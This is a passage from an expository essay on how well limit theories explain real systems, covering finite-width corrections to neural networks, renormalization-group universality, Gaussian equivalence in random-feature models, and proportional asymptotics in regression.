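*Non-leptonic kaon decays at large $N_c$* (2016) found that the corrections to the two amplitudes are large and exactly anticorrelated, so that one amplitude rises as the other falls. Such corrections strongly affect the ratio. If two amplitudes start out equal and change by factors of $1+\delta$ and $1-\delta$, then $\delta = 1/3$ doubles their ratio and $\delta = 0.88$ multiplies it by about 16. The same study found only small corrections to a closely related quantity, which describes how kaons turn into their antiparticles.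 *Dissecting the $\Delta I= 1/2$ rule at large $N_c$* (2020) raises the worry that if one neglected correction has to be this large, there is no clear reason to trust approximations that neglect the others. The simulations suggest judging such approximations separately for each quantity, because good results for meson masses do not guarantee good results for a ratio of decay amplitudes, even in the same theory at the same $N$.

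### Expanding a network in depth over width

Neural networks are easier than QCD in one respect, because theorists have solved the infinite-width limit and can calculate corrections to it directly. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin, write the probability distribution of a trained network's output $f$ as

$$p(f) = p_0(f) + \frac{p_1(f)}{n} + \frac{p_2(f)}{n^2} + \dots$$

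and calculate the first correction, $p_1$. Before training, the outputs of an infinitely wide network follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, over the random choice of weights. In a wide finite network the distribution is nearly Gaussian, and how nearly depends on depth as well as width.

A deep linear network, in which $\sigma$ leaves every number unchanged, shows why the correction depends on depth, which $L$ now denotes. Hanin tracks the squared length of the signal from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies it by an independent random factor, an average of $n$ squared Gaussian draws, with mean 1 and variance $2/n$. At width 1,000, a typical factor is within about 4.5 per cent of 1, but the factors multiply, so their random deviations accumulate with depth.

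All the neurons in a layer receive the same incoming signal. If it happens to be long, they all tend to have large values, and their values are no longer independent. Roberts and Yaida measure this by the covariance of two neurons' squared values, relative to the square of the mean. In the last layer it is

$$\left(1+\frac{2}{n}\right)^{L-1} - 1 \;\approx\; \frac{2(L-1)}{n}$$

The effective small parameter is therefore roughly the depth-to-width ratio $r = L/n$, rather than $1/n$, and it acts as a coupling between neurons. The same holds for other activation functions if the initial weights have the critical variance, at which signals neither grow nor shrink exponentially with depth. In Hanin's theorem for this case, the leading correction is $L/n$ times a constant that depends on the activation function.

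For a network of depth 10 and width 1,000, $r$ is 0.01 and the covariance is 0.018, so the Gaussian limit describes the network well. With depth 100 and width 500, $r$ is 0.2 and the covariance is 0.48. The first three terms of the series for this deeper network are 0.396, 0.078 and 0.010. Their steady decrease suggests that a few terms are enough, but the first term alone leaves out almost a fifth of the total.

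Roberts and Yaida distinguish three cases. When $r$ is close to zero, the infinite-width description works, but the network is not meaningfully deep. When $r$ is small but not zero, the first correction should be accurate. When $r$ is large, outputs vary so much between random starts that the network is useless in practice. For Llama-3.1-70B, the number of layers divided by the feedforward width is about 0.003. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the formulas above describe fully connected networks before training. Language models also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and allow a larger ratio before the fluctuations become too large.

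Researchers' proofs cover less than their calculations. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proved that the output's distance from a Gaussian shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ at fixed depth, for a broad class of activation functions and initial weights. When depth grows too, the general proof holds only if depth grows no faster than $(\log_2 n)^{1/3}$, which rises from 2.2 at a width of 1,000 to 2.7 at a width of a million. For some special cases, including ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and a single input, Celli proved a much tighter bound of order $L/n$.

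### How the kernel fluctuates and moves

At finite width, the neural tangent kernel varies between random initializations and changes during training. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, calculated the size of both effects in fully connected ReLU networks.

For the variation between random starts, they compared the mean of $K(x,x)^2$ with the square of the mean of $K(x,x)$. This ratio is exactly 1 if the kernel never varies. They proved that it equals $e^{5L/n}$ up to constant factors, so the kernel stays random even in an enormous network if depth and width are comparable. The unknown constants make the result hard to apply to a particular network. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, removed them by letting depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio $r$. At the critical variance,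 and with an input much narrower than the hidden layers, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[K^2]}{\mathbb{E}[K]^2} = \frac{e^{5r}}{2r}\left(1 - \frac{1-e^{-4r}}{4r}\right) \approx 1 + \frac{11}{3}\,r$$

where the last expression holds for small $r$. They tested their formulas on networks of width 100, 200 and 500, with 500 random starts for each, and the results agreed well for sufficiently deep and wide networks.

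| | Depth 10, width 1,000 | Depth 100, width 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-to-width ratio $r$ | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Covariance in a linear network | 0.018 | 0.48 |
| First-order estimate | 0.018 | 0.40 |
| Relative variance of the ReLU kernel | 0.037 | 1.12 |
| First-order estimate | 0.037 | 0.73 |

The square root of the kernel's variance gives its typical deviation from the mean, which is 19 per cent in the shallower network and 106 per cent in the deeper one. Even 19 per cent is far from negligible, although $r$ is only 0.01. In the deeper network, an infinite-width formula with a single fixed kernel gives little information about any particular random start.

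The kernel's movement during training follows from the chain rule. For the squared loss and very small steps,

$$\frac{dK(x,x')}{dt} = -\frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} O_3(x,x',x_j)\,(f(x_j)-y_j), \qquad O_3(x,x',x_j) = \nabla_\theta K(x,x')\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$$

The new quantity $O_3$ measures how a gradient step on example $x_j$ changes the kernel. It vanishes at infinite width and is of order $1/n$ in a wide network of fixed depth. It also changes during training, at a rate set by a fourth-order quantity $O_4$, which depends on a fifth, and so on without end. Yaida explains in *Effective Theory of Deep Neural Networks* that, to first order in $1/n$, one can treat $O_4$ as constant, which leaves a finite set of equations.

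Hanin and Nica calculated the average movement of $K(x,x)$ in one gradient step on a single example. Relative to the kernel's mean, and per unit of learning rate, it is

$$\frac{L^2}{n\,n_0}\,e^{5L/n}$$

up to constant factors, where $n_0$ is the number of inputs. By this formula, one step moves the kernel about 500 times further in the deeper network than in the shallower one. Part of the difference is an artefact of using the same learning rate for both. The kernel's mean grows in proportion to depth, so a deeper network needs a smaller learning rate to change its output by the same amount. With that adjustment, the factor is about 50.

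A kernel that changes during training can adapt to the data, which is a weak form of feature learning. Hanin and Nica conjectured that networks with a small but nonzero $L/n$ are stable enough to train and flexible enough to learn features in this sense.

### When a small parameter does not mean a small correction

Two networks of the same shape can have very different corrections, because the correction depends on the variance of the initial weights as well as on the ratio $r$. Seleznova and Kutyniok found that the kernel of a deep, wide ReLU network hardly varies when this variance is below a critical value, but that just above it the kernel's fluctuations grow exponentially with $r$.

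The correction can also be larger for some quantities than for others in the same network. In the linear network of depth 10 and width 1,000, the average fourth power of an output is only 2 per cent above the Gaussian value. The average twentieth power, which depends mostly on rare, extreme outputs, is 2.2 times the Gaussian value. The limit is therefore accurate for this network's typical outputs but poor for its extreme ones, which matters when bounding the chance of an unusual output.

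A coefficient can also grow with training time. The kernel's speed is proportional to the errors that remain, so it keeps moving for as long as some error persists. An error along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda$ lasts for a time of about $m/(\eta\lambda)$. If the kernel moves at a speed of about $(\eta/m)(c/n)$ while the error lasts, for some constant $c$, its total movement is about

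$$\frac{c}{n\lambda}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $c = 1$, this is 0.001 for a pattern with $\lambda = 1$, which the network learns quickly. For a pattern with $\lambda = 0.001$ it is 1, so the correction is as large as the kernel itself. The expansion may therefore describe early training well and fail on the patterns that take longest to learn.

More data can have a similar effect. In the linearized network, the squared distance the parameters travel to fit the data is the sum of $c_k^2/\lambda_k$, where $c_k$ is the initial error along the $k$-th eigenvector. The argument for linearization depends on this distance being of order one. But if 10,000 labels each contain a random error of size about 1, and most eigenvalues are also about 1, the squared distance is about 10,000. At a width of 10,000 the curvature is about 0.01, so the bound on the neglected second-order term is about 50, when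 it needs to be well below 1. The linearization might still work, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

Higher orders also take a lot of computation. For a dataset of $D$ examples, Roberts and Yaida count about $D^2$ numbers in the infinite-width description and about $D^4$ with the first correction included. With 1,000 examples, the count rises from about a million to about a trillion.

A series can also have finite terms and still not converge. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, expanded the average loss in powers of training time for a model that learns a large array of numbers as a sum of simple products. Every term stays finite as the model grows, but the series is only formal, meaning that adding more terms need not bring it closer to the true loss. In several cases they summed it by other means, and the results agreed very well with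 experiments. They also showed that the scaling of the initial weights, the model and the target determines which terms dominate. The symmetric version of the model has no kernel limit.

The hardest failure to notice is an effect that no order of the series contains. The function $2^{-n}$, for example, shrinks faster than any power of $1/n$, so every coefficient in its expansion is zero. Such an effect arises in ReLU networks without biases, where each neuron has an even chance at initialization of being off for a given input. All $n$ neurons in a layer are therefore off with probability $2^{-n}$, and then no signal reaches the output. With 100 layers of width 10, this happens about 9 per cent of the time, but at width 1,000 it almost never happens.

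That effect is harmless in networks of ordinary size, but others may not be. The series for $e^{-n/500}$ also has only zero coefficients, yet at $n = 1{,}000$ the function is 0.14, over a hundred times larger than $1/n$. Calculating more terms would never reveal such an effect, but training networks of several widths might, which is one reason to run experiments even when the series looks well behaved.

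### Expanding around a limit without features

Some researchers doubt that the infinite-width kernel is a sensible place to start. It lacks feature learning, and Seleznova and Kutyniok point out that trained networks often perform differently from the corresponding kernel methods. If width goes to infinity first and depth afterwards, the kernel also loses all dependence on the data, which suggests that very deep networks in this regime would generalize poorly. If the kernel predicts badly, it might still do so after a small correction.

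Yaida replies that infinite width is only a starting point, and that the theory changes qualitatively at the next order in 1/width. At that order, the kernel changes during training, representations adapt to the data, and the result depends on the training algorithm, as it does in practice. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) makes the same argument in terms of interactions between neurons, which vanish at infinite width but are present at finite width.

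This answers the objection that the expansion cannot describe feature learning at all, but it does not show that the expansion describes enough of it. If a trained network makes far fewer errors than its limiting kernel, the correction must be large in at least that respect, and a first-order estimate of a large correction is unreliable. In the table, the first-order estimate for the deeper network already misses a third of the kernel's variance. A modest change in the kernel could still improve predictions considerably if it affects directions with small eigenvalues, where the network learns slowly. Whether it does depends on the task, so one has to calculate the first-order prediction for a particular dataset and compare it with trained networks. Roberts and Yaida say they checked their formulas numerically, but they deliberately left the plots out of the book.

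The objection is also weaker against an expansion around a limit in which the infinite network already learns features, as it does under mean-field scaling or its extension to deep networks, μP. The finite-width correction then only has to adjust the features instead of creating them.

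## Checking whether the omitted details matter

A correction in powers of $1/n$ fixes only one unrealistic assumption, infinite width. Most limit results make others, such as random inputs, a single hidden layer or vanishingly small training steps, and nobody can work out a correction for each. The third check doesn't require these corrections, because an unrealistic model can still explain a real system if the details it gets wrong don't affect the behaviour in question.

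Physicists can sometimes show by calculation that details don't matter, and their best example involves fluids and magnets. Below 647 kelvin, water and steam can exist side by side with different densities. The difference in density shrinks to zero as the temperature $T$ rises to this critical value, $T_c$, and a magnet's magnetization vanishes in much the same way at its own critical temperature. Both quantities shrink in proportion to $t^\beta$ for some exponent $\beta$, where $t = |T - T_c|/T_c$ measures the distance from the critical temperature.

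*Explaining Universality* (Wu, 2021) gives the measured exponent for fluids as close to 0.33. In manganese fluoride, a magnetic crystal whose spins lie along a single axis, the corresponding exponent is about 0.335. Mean-field theory, an older approach that replaces each spin's neighbours by their average, predicts 0.5 (Menon and Callender, *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*). The difference is easy to measure. At $t = 0.001$, $t^\beta$ is about 0.10 for an exponent of 0.33 and about 0.03 for 0.5.

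Physicists call this agreement between very different materials universality. The renormalization group explains why it occurs, whereas calculating the exponent separately for water and for the crystal would only confirm that they agree.

### One step of renormalization

In the Ising model on a square grid, $\kappa = J/kT$ is the strength of the link between neighbouring spins relative to the temperature. We divide the grid into blocks of 3 by 3 spins and replace each block with one spin that points the way most of its nine spins do. The new grid has a ninth as many spins. We shrink it so that neighbours are again one unit apart, then find the link strength $\kappa'$ at which an ordinary Ising model behaves like the new grid. The renormalization group repeats these steps many times.

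Finding $\kappa'$ is hard for the majority rule but easy for a single chain of spins, if we remove every second spin instead. Suppose that $s_2$ sits between $s_1$ and $s_3$. Adding up the probability factors for both values of $s_2$ gives

$$\sum_{s_2=\pm1} e^{\kappa s_2(s_1+s_3)} = \begin{cases} 2\cosh 2\kappa & \text{if } s_1 = s_3 \\ 2 & \text{if } s_1 \neq s_3 \end{cases}$$

A direct link of strength $\kappa'$ between $s_1$ and $s_3$ would favour agreement by a factor of $e^{2\kappa'}$. The shorter chain therefore behaves exactly like the old one if

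$$\kappa' = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\cosh 2\kappa$$

Starting from $\kappa = 1$, successive steps give 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11. The strength falls towards zero from any starting value, so every chain looks disordered from far enough away and has no phase transition at any positive temperature.

In two dimensions, removing spins also creates links between more distant spins, and no simple exact rule exists. Migdal and Kadanoff found a crude but useful approximation in the 1970s. It moves half of the links sideways, which doubles the strength of the others, and then applies the chain rule to these doubled links. The result is $\kappa' = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\cosh 4\kappa$, and it behaves quite differently:

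| Starting $\kappa$ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3000 | 0.297 | 0.292 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| 0.3047 | 0.305 | 0.305 | 0.305 | 0.305 |
| 0.3100 | 0.314 | 0.320 | 0.330 | 0.348 |

Repeated blurring makes links weaker than 0.3047 fade away and stronger ones grow without bound. A link strength of 0.3047 stays the same, so it is a fixed point. It describes a magnet at its critical temperature, which has clusters of aligned spins of every size and therefore looks the same after blurring.

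The rule's behaviour near the fixed point determines the exponents. Each step there multiplies the distance from the fixed point by about 1.68, the slope of the rule at that point, and halves the correlation length, counted in sites. If the distance starts at $\delta$, it reaches order one after $k$ steps, where $1.68^k \delta \approx 1$. The original correlation length was therefore about $2^k$, or $\delta^{-1.34}$. The exact result is $\delta^{-1}$, and the approximation puts the critical temperature at $kT \approx 3.28J$ instead of $2.27J$. More careful rules give more accurate values.

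### Relevant and irrelevant details

A realistic description of a material needs many numbers besides $\kappa$, including the strengths of links between distant spins. Close to a fixed point, one can usually combine these numbers so that a step shrinking lengths by a factor $b$ multiplies each combination by $b^y$, where $y$ depends on the combination. Physicists call a combination relevant if $y$ is positive and irrelevant if $y$ is negative.

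In the three-dimensional Ising model, the temperature's distance from $T_c$ has $y \approx 1.59$, while the irrelevant combination that shrinks most slowly has $y \approx -0.83$. After ten steps that each halve the lengths, the first has grown by a factor of about 60,000 and the second has shrunk to 0.3 per cent of its original size. Once we have adjusted the temperature and the pressure or magnetic field, the differences between water molecules and spins affect only irrelevant combinations. Both systems therefore approach the same fixed point and share its exponents, so physicists say they belong to the same universality class.

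The same calculation also shows that a model must get some details right. According to Lavis and colleagues, the two most important are the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that vanishes at the critical point. The Ising value of $\beta$ is 0.125 in two dimensions and 0.33 in three. Physicists normally put iron and nickel in a different class from water (Wu puts them in the same one) because the spins in these metals can point in any direction in space. Their class has a $\beta$ of about 0.37.

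Universality also applies only to some properties. Water's critical temperature is 647 kelvin and iron's is 1,043, and arguments about fixed points don't predict either number. So it makes little sense to call a detail irrelevant without specifying which properties it doesn't affect.

### Explaining with a caricature

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, drew a general lesson from cases like this. Their main example is a lattice gas, in which particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide by simple rules. No real fluid works this way, yet after averaging, the model reproduces the curved velocity profile of a fluid in a pipe. According to Batterman and Rice, the model explains real fluids because a separate argument shows that all the details on which they differ are irrelevant, not merely because they have some features in common. The same argument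 identifies the features that matter, which here are local interactions, conservation laws and symmetry.

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raised three objections. First, if a lattice gas explains water because both belong to one universality class, then water should equally explain the lattice gas, which nobody believes. Second, flowing to the same fixed point is a common feature, so the account may be a version of the view it rejects. Third, we can completely explain a fluid's behaviour by its symmetry without explaining why the fluid has that symmetry.

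*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defence of Batterman and Rice, replies that they want to explain a pattern across many systems, and that neither the lattice gas nor the water explains it. This answers the first objection, but it means that the model alone no longer explains the behaviour of any particular fluid, because someone must first show that the fluid belongs to the class. The second objection seems to be mostly about what counts as a common feature, since both sides need the calculation to show that two systems share a fixed point.

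Whichever side is right, a solvable model that behaves like a real neural network helps explain the network's behavior only if there is reason to think that the differences between them do not matter. Without such a reason, the similarity might be a coincidence.

### Whether the method needs an infinite magnet

A finite magnet never reaches the critical fixed point, because its correlation length is finite and shrinks at every renormalization step. Batterman therefore claims that the renormalization group requires an infinite system.

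Wu replies that the explanation does not require a system to reach the fixed point. Exponents come from how systems move near the fixed point, and nothing moves at the point itself. Experimenters also measure exponents at temperatures close to $T_c$, not exactly at it. Wu uses Wilson and Kogut's picture of a ball released just beside a mountain ridge. The ball rolls along the ridge almost to a saddle, slows down there, and later falls away to one side. Similarly, a magnet close to its critical temperature stays near the fixed point for many steps. Under the approximate rule above, a magnet that starts 0.0001 away from the fixed point takes about 12 steps to get 0.05 away.

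Wu then proves that classifying systems by whether they linger near a fixed point gives the same universality classes as the usual definition, provided that four conditions hold. One of them generalizes a result about the Ising model. The others are plausible, but nobody has shown that they hold generally or settled how to measure distance between systems. An infinite magnet slightly away from $T_c$ also lingers, so the argument covers a finite magnet only if the magnet is much larger than its correlation length. A grid 1,000 spins wide can be halved only about ten times before a single spin is left.

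Luo and Chua think this and related work largely answer Batterman's worry. Wu's version is also more useful for someone judging a limit in deep learning, because it addresses how long a finite system behaves like the fixed point.

### Replacing random features with Gaussian ones

Learning theory has its own theorems about which details matter. The clearest ones are about random-feature models, which are two-layer networks in which training adjusts only the output weights and the input weights $w_i$ keep their random starting values. These models are difficult to analyze exactly because the features $\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$ are not Gaussian and depend on each other in complicated ways.

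Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved that a much simpler model has the same training and test errors in the limit. It replaces each feature as follows:

$$\sigma(w_i \cdot x) \;\longrightarrow\; \mu_0 + \mu_1\, w_i \cdot x + \mu_2 z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is independent Gaussian noise. If $G$ is a standard Gaussian number, the constants are

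$$\mu_0 = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(G)], \qquad \mu_1 = \mathbb{E}[G\sigma(G)], \qquad \mu_2^2 = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(G)^2] - \mu_0^2 - \mu_1^2$$

In the limit, the replacement features have the same means and covariances as the originals. The activation function affects the errors only through three constants, which are about 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30 for the ReLU, so two activation functions with the same constants give the same errors.

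The proof replaces one model's training examples with the other's, one at a time, and shows that all the replacements together barely change the result. This works because a prediction is a sum of many weakly dependent features, so a version of the central limit theorem makes it nearly Gaussian in both models. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, a smooth convex loss and a smooth activation function with $\sigma(-u) = -\sigma(u)$. It also requires the input dimension $d$, the width and the number of examples to grow together at fixed ratios.

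Hu and Lu's simulations closely matched the simpler model with only 200 inputs and 600 examples. One simulation used the ReLU, which the theorem does not cover. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* that later researchers extended such results to some neural tangent models and other settings, and found that Gaussian replacements often predict errors accurately even for features from trained networks and for real data.

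This is a proven case of universality, with an explicit list of the quantities that matter. But the replacement features contain only a linear function of the input, plus noise, so in this limit the nonlinear network learns no more about its target than a noisy linear model would.

### Where the replacement fails

Wen and colleagues let the width and the number of examples grow in proportion to $d^2$ instead of $d$, which gives the model enough data to learn quadratic functions. They compared polynomial targets with random coefficients spread over all input directions to targets that depended on the input only through a single direction $u$. The Gaussian replacement predicts the same errors for both. In simulations with $d = 50$, this prediction was accurate for the random polynomial, but for the single-direction target it was accurate only when the training and test losses were both quadratic.

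Suppose, for example, that the target is $(G^2 - 1)/\sqrt{2}$, where $G = u \cdot x$. This has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard Gaussian, but it is positive only 32 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent. A model that learns the target inherits this lopsided distribution. The replacement gives the correct average squared error, which depends only on means and covariances, but not the correct share of predictions with the wrong sign, which depends on the whole distribution.

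Wen and colleagues repaired the theory by keeping the few non-Gaussian components tied to the target and replacing everything else with Gaussian features. They proved that this mixed model gives the correct errors for a large class of targets. Most of the details are still irrelevant, except for a small set that depends on the task.

*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "universality" for three claims: that the errors match those for Gaussian data, that the predictions have a Gaussian distribution, or that the trained weights do. The first can hold without the second. In one experiment with 30 inputs and 50 examples, each input value clustered around two points. With a squared loss, the error matched that for Gaussian data even though the predictions were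 not Gaussian. When the loss included some absolute error, the errors no longer matched.

The theory splits a prediction into Gaussian noise and a part that carries the learned signal, $\mu \cdot x$, where $\mu$ is the average of the trained weights over training sets. If the weights are roughly Gaussian, the prediction is Gaussian if and only if the signal part is. The general formulas rely on an unproved extension of a theorem about Gaussian data, though the simulations support them.

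In both papers, the failure occurs when the trained model aligns with structure in the data. This is worrying for deep learning because feature learning roughly means aligning with such structure. Language models also train with a loss that is not quadratic. The theorems don't establish how large the errors would be in such networks, because they cover models that are linear in their trained weights.

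### Similar representations in different networks

Universality in physics began as an observation, and some researchers see something similar in deep learning. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues argued that different networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. They gave two networks the same inputs, found each input's nearest neighbours in each network's representation, and counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. Among 78 image models, those that solved more tasks resembled each other more. Better language models also resembled image models more when the language models were given captions and the image models were given the matching pictures. This overlap was still small, reaching only about 0.16, where 1 means identical lists.

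Gröger and colleagues tested this again in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They found that common similarity measures give higher scores to wider and deeper networks even when the representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling how inputs were paired across the two networks and comparing the real score with the shuffled scores. After the correction, measures that compare whole representations showed little convergence. Lists of nearest neighbours still overlapped, but the distances to those neighbours no longer agreed.

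The networks therefore seem to represent the same things as similar, though the wider geometry of their representations may differ. Even this narrower agreement does not show which details of a network are irrelevant. The representations may agree, for example, because the networks were trained on similar data rather than because their architectures make no difference. Simon and colleagues list common representations among the universal phenomena that a theory should explain, and compare them with critical phenomena in physics. The comparison fairly describes what needs explaining, but similarity scores depend on the choice of measure, whereas critical exponents are precise numbers that agree across materials.

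### Whether deep networks have a derived flow

For networks before training, theorists have derived something close to a renormalization flow, with depth in place of scale. Roberts and Yaida follow the average squared signal $q_\ell$ from layer to layer in an infinitely wide network. With no biases and critical initial weights, the activation function $\tanh$ gives

$$q_{\ell+1} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tanh^2(\sqrt{q_\ell}\,G)\right] \approx q_\ell - 2q_\ell^2$$

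when the signal is small. After many layers, $q_\ell$ is close to $1/(2\ell)$ whatever its initial size, or about 0.01 at layer 50. The sine function leads to $1/\ell$, so the rate of decay is the same and only the constant differs. The ReLU belongs to another class, in which the signal keeps its initial size at every depth. This calculation does show which details of an activation function fade with depth, but it describes random networks that have learned nothing.

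*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) builds a renormalization method for learning. It covers a class of weakly nonlinear networks, outside the kernel regime, that train on data with power-law statistics. The method sorts changes to the model into relevant and irrelevant ones, and it predicts a form of universality when data is plentiful. This universality comes from a fixed point that resembles a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, much like the output of an infinitely wide random network. The paper derives the renormalization flow rather than only drawing an analogy, but because the networks are only weakly nonlinear, it does not establish what happens when training changes representations a great deal.

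No comparable derivation exists for a deep network that learns strong features from natural data. The main surveys of 2026 still rely on analogy. Huang and Deng recommend universality as part of a physicist's way of thinking, and say that the regularity of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and data, suggests a comparison with critical systems. They add that the mechanism behind these laws is still being investigated. They also report that a result borrowed from random matrix theory fits poorly. The theory predicts a standard shape for the distribution of most eigenvalues of certain large random matrices, but in trained networks, the matrices of second derivatives of the loss have more large eigenvalues than this shape allows.

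Without a derived flow, researchers can still test one detail at a time. They can replace the training inputs with Gaussian ones of the same covariance, or change the activation function, and measure whether the behaviour of interest persists. If it does, the result supports ignoring that detail at the sizes tested, but gives less reason to ignore it in a network a thousand times larger. A physicist who knows that a detail has $y = -0.83$ can calculate how much of it will remain at the larger size.

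## Choosing which quantities grow together

Every limit result describes a sequence of growing systems, and theorists choose the sequence. In the neural tangent kernel limit, width grows while depth, data and training time stay fixed. Real networks are large in all of these respects, so the fourth check is whether a different sequence would describe them better. Statisticians faced the same choice in regression, where changing the limit can double the predicted error for the same dataset.

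In statistics, $n$ usually means the number of observations rather than the width of a network, and $p$ means the number of parameters. Classical theory keeps $p$ fixed and lets $n$ grow. The estimates then approach the true values, their errors follow a bell curve, and a simple formula that standard software still uses gives their size. Proportional asymptotics instead lets $n$ and $p$ grow together at a fixed ratio $\gamma = p/n$.

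### One regression, two limits

Suppose that each observation is $y_i = x_i \cdot \beta + \varepsilon_i$, where the $p$ inputs in $x_i$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has variance 1. Least squares estimates $\beta$ by minimizing the sum of squared errors. Its excess prediction error $E$ is the average squared difference between its prediction for a new input $x$ and the best possible prediction, $x \cdot \beta$. If $X$ is the $n \times p$ matrix of inputs and $s_1, \dots, s_p$ are the eigenvalues of $X^TX/n$, averaging over the noise gives

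$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{1}{s_k}$$

In the classical limit every $s_k$ approaches 1, so $E \approx p/n$. With $n = 100$ and $p = 50$, this is 0.50.

But 100 observations are too few to bring 50 eigenvalues close to 1. In the proportional limit with $\gamma = 0.5$, they spread out between $(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2 \approx 0.09$ and $(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2 \approx 2.91$. The small ones matter most because the formula divides by them. The average of $1/s_k$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 2, which gives

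$$E \approx \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 1.00$$

If the inputs are Gaussian and we average over them too, the error is exactly $p/(n-p-1) = 50/49$, or about 1.02. The classical formula is therefore wrong by a factor of two, and the proportional one by 2 per cent.

| Parameters $p$, with $n = 100$ | Classical, $p/n$ | Proportional, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
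| 20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 4.21 |
| 95 | 0.95 | 19.0 | 23.8 |

The extra error arises because the prediction error $E$ itself acts as additional noise in the equivalent problem that *Dimension free ridge regression* (Cheng and Montanari, 2022) uses to analyze regression. The noise variance is then $1 + E$ instead of 1, so the classical formula gives $E = \gamma(1 + E)$, which means $E = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

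Finite-size corrections to the classical limit would not have helped much. In powers of $1/n$, the exact answer is

$$\frac{p}{n-p-1} = \frac{p}{n} + \frac{p(p+1)}{n^2} + \frac{p(p+1)^2}{n^3} + \dots$$

For $n = 100$ and $p = 50$, the first three terms are 0.50, 0.26 and 0.13. The coefficients grow with $p$, so the terms shrink only as fast as powers of $p/n$, however large $n$ is. The proportional limit sums the leading part of every term.

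### From Huber's question to a fixed ratio

In *Robust Regression*, Huber (1973) studied what happens to M-estimators when the number of parameters $p$ grows with the number of observations $n$. M-estimators replace the squared error with another function, often one less sensitive to outliers. Huber expanded the results essentially in powers of $p/n$, and the first few terms agreed very well with simulations, in most cases down to four observations per parameter.

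Huber also found that the classical theory fails if $p/n$ tends to a positive constant. The error of at least one combination of the least-squares coefficients then does not approach a bell curve, as Bickel (2012) explains in *Robustness and High Dimensional Data*. Theorists therefore tried to find out how fast $p$ could grow before the classical results failed. Their conditions involved $\epsilon$, the largest influence that any observation has on its own fitted value. Huber required $p^2\epsilon$ to go to zero. In *Asymptotic Behavior of M-Estimators for the Linear Model*, Yohai and Maronna (1979) required only that $p^{3/2}\epsilon$ go to zero. Since $\epsilon$ is at least $p/n$, these conditions require $p$ to grow more slowly than $n^{1/3}$ and $n^{2/5}$, respectively. With a million observations, $n^{1/3}$ is 100 and $n^{2/5}$ is about 250.

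In 2013, Noureddine El Karoui, Derek Bean and colleagues studied robust regression with $p$ comparable to $n$, as did David Donoho and Andrea Montanari in *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation*. According to *A unifying tutorial on Approximate Message Passing* (2021), an M-estimator at a fixed ratio $p/n$ behaves as if the data contained extra Gaussian noise. Its variance is therefore higher than the classical lower bound, especially when $p$ is close to $n$.

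### Logistic regression with five observations per parameter

In these linear models, the estimates are noisier than the classical theory predicts but still correct on average. In logistic regression, they are also biased. This method estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient develops heart disease, as

$$P(y = 1) = \frac{e^{t}}{1+e^{t}}, \qquad t = x \cdot \beta$$

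and chooses the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. Textbooks often say that the classical formulas are reasonably safe with five or ten observations per parameter.

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 observations with 800 independent Gaussian inputs, or 0.2 inputs per observation. They gave the log-odds $t$ a variance of 5, so that most outcomes were neither certain nor completely unpredictable. The estimated coefficients were centred on about 1.5 times their true values, which makes the model overconfident. When $t = 2$, the true probability is 88 per cent, but multiplying $t$ by 1.5 gives a prediction of 95 per cent. With ten observations per parameter, the coefficients were still 17 per cent too large.

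The standard errors and tests were wrong too. For inputs with no effect, the estimates had a standard deviation of 4.75, but the classical formula predicted 2.66. A test that should reject a true null hypothesis 5 per cent of the time rejected it 10.8 per cent of the time. At the 0.01 per cent level, which matters when researchers test thousands of genes at once, it gave about 14 times as many false positives as it should have.

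Statisticians already knew that logistic regression is biased in small samples, and had derived corrections of order $1/n$. Sur and Candès report that such corrections do not produce valid tests at these ratios. They instead solved the problem in the proportional limit, where three equations determine the bias and variance of the estimates and the distribution of the usual test statistic. These equations depend only on $p/n$ and the variance of $t$. At a ratio of 0.1, they give a bias factor of 1.1678. Simulations gave 1.1703 with 200 parameters and 1.1681 with 800. With 400 parameters, the corrected 5 per cent test rejected 5.03 per cent of true null hypotheses.

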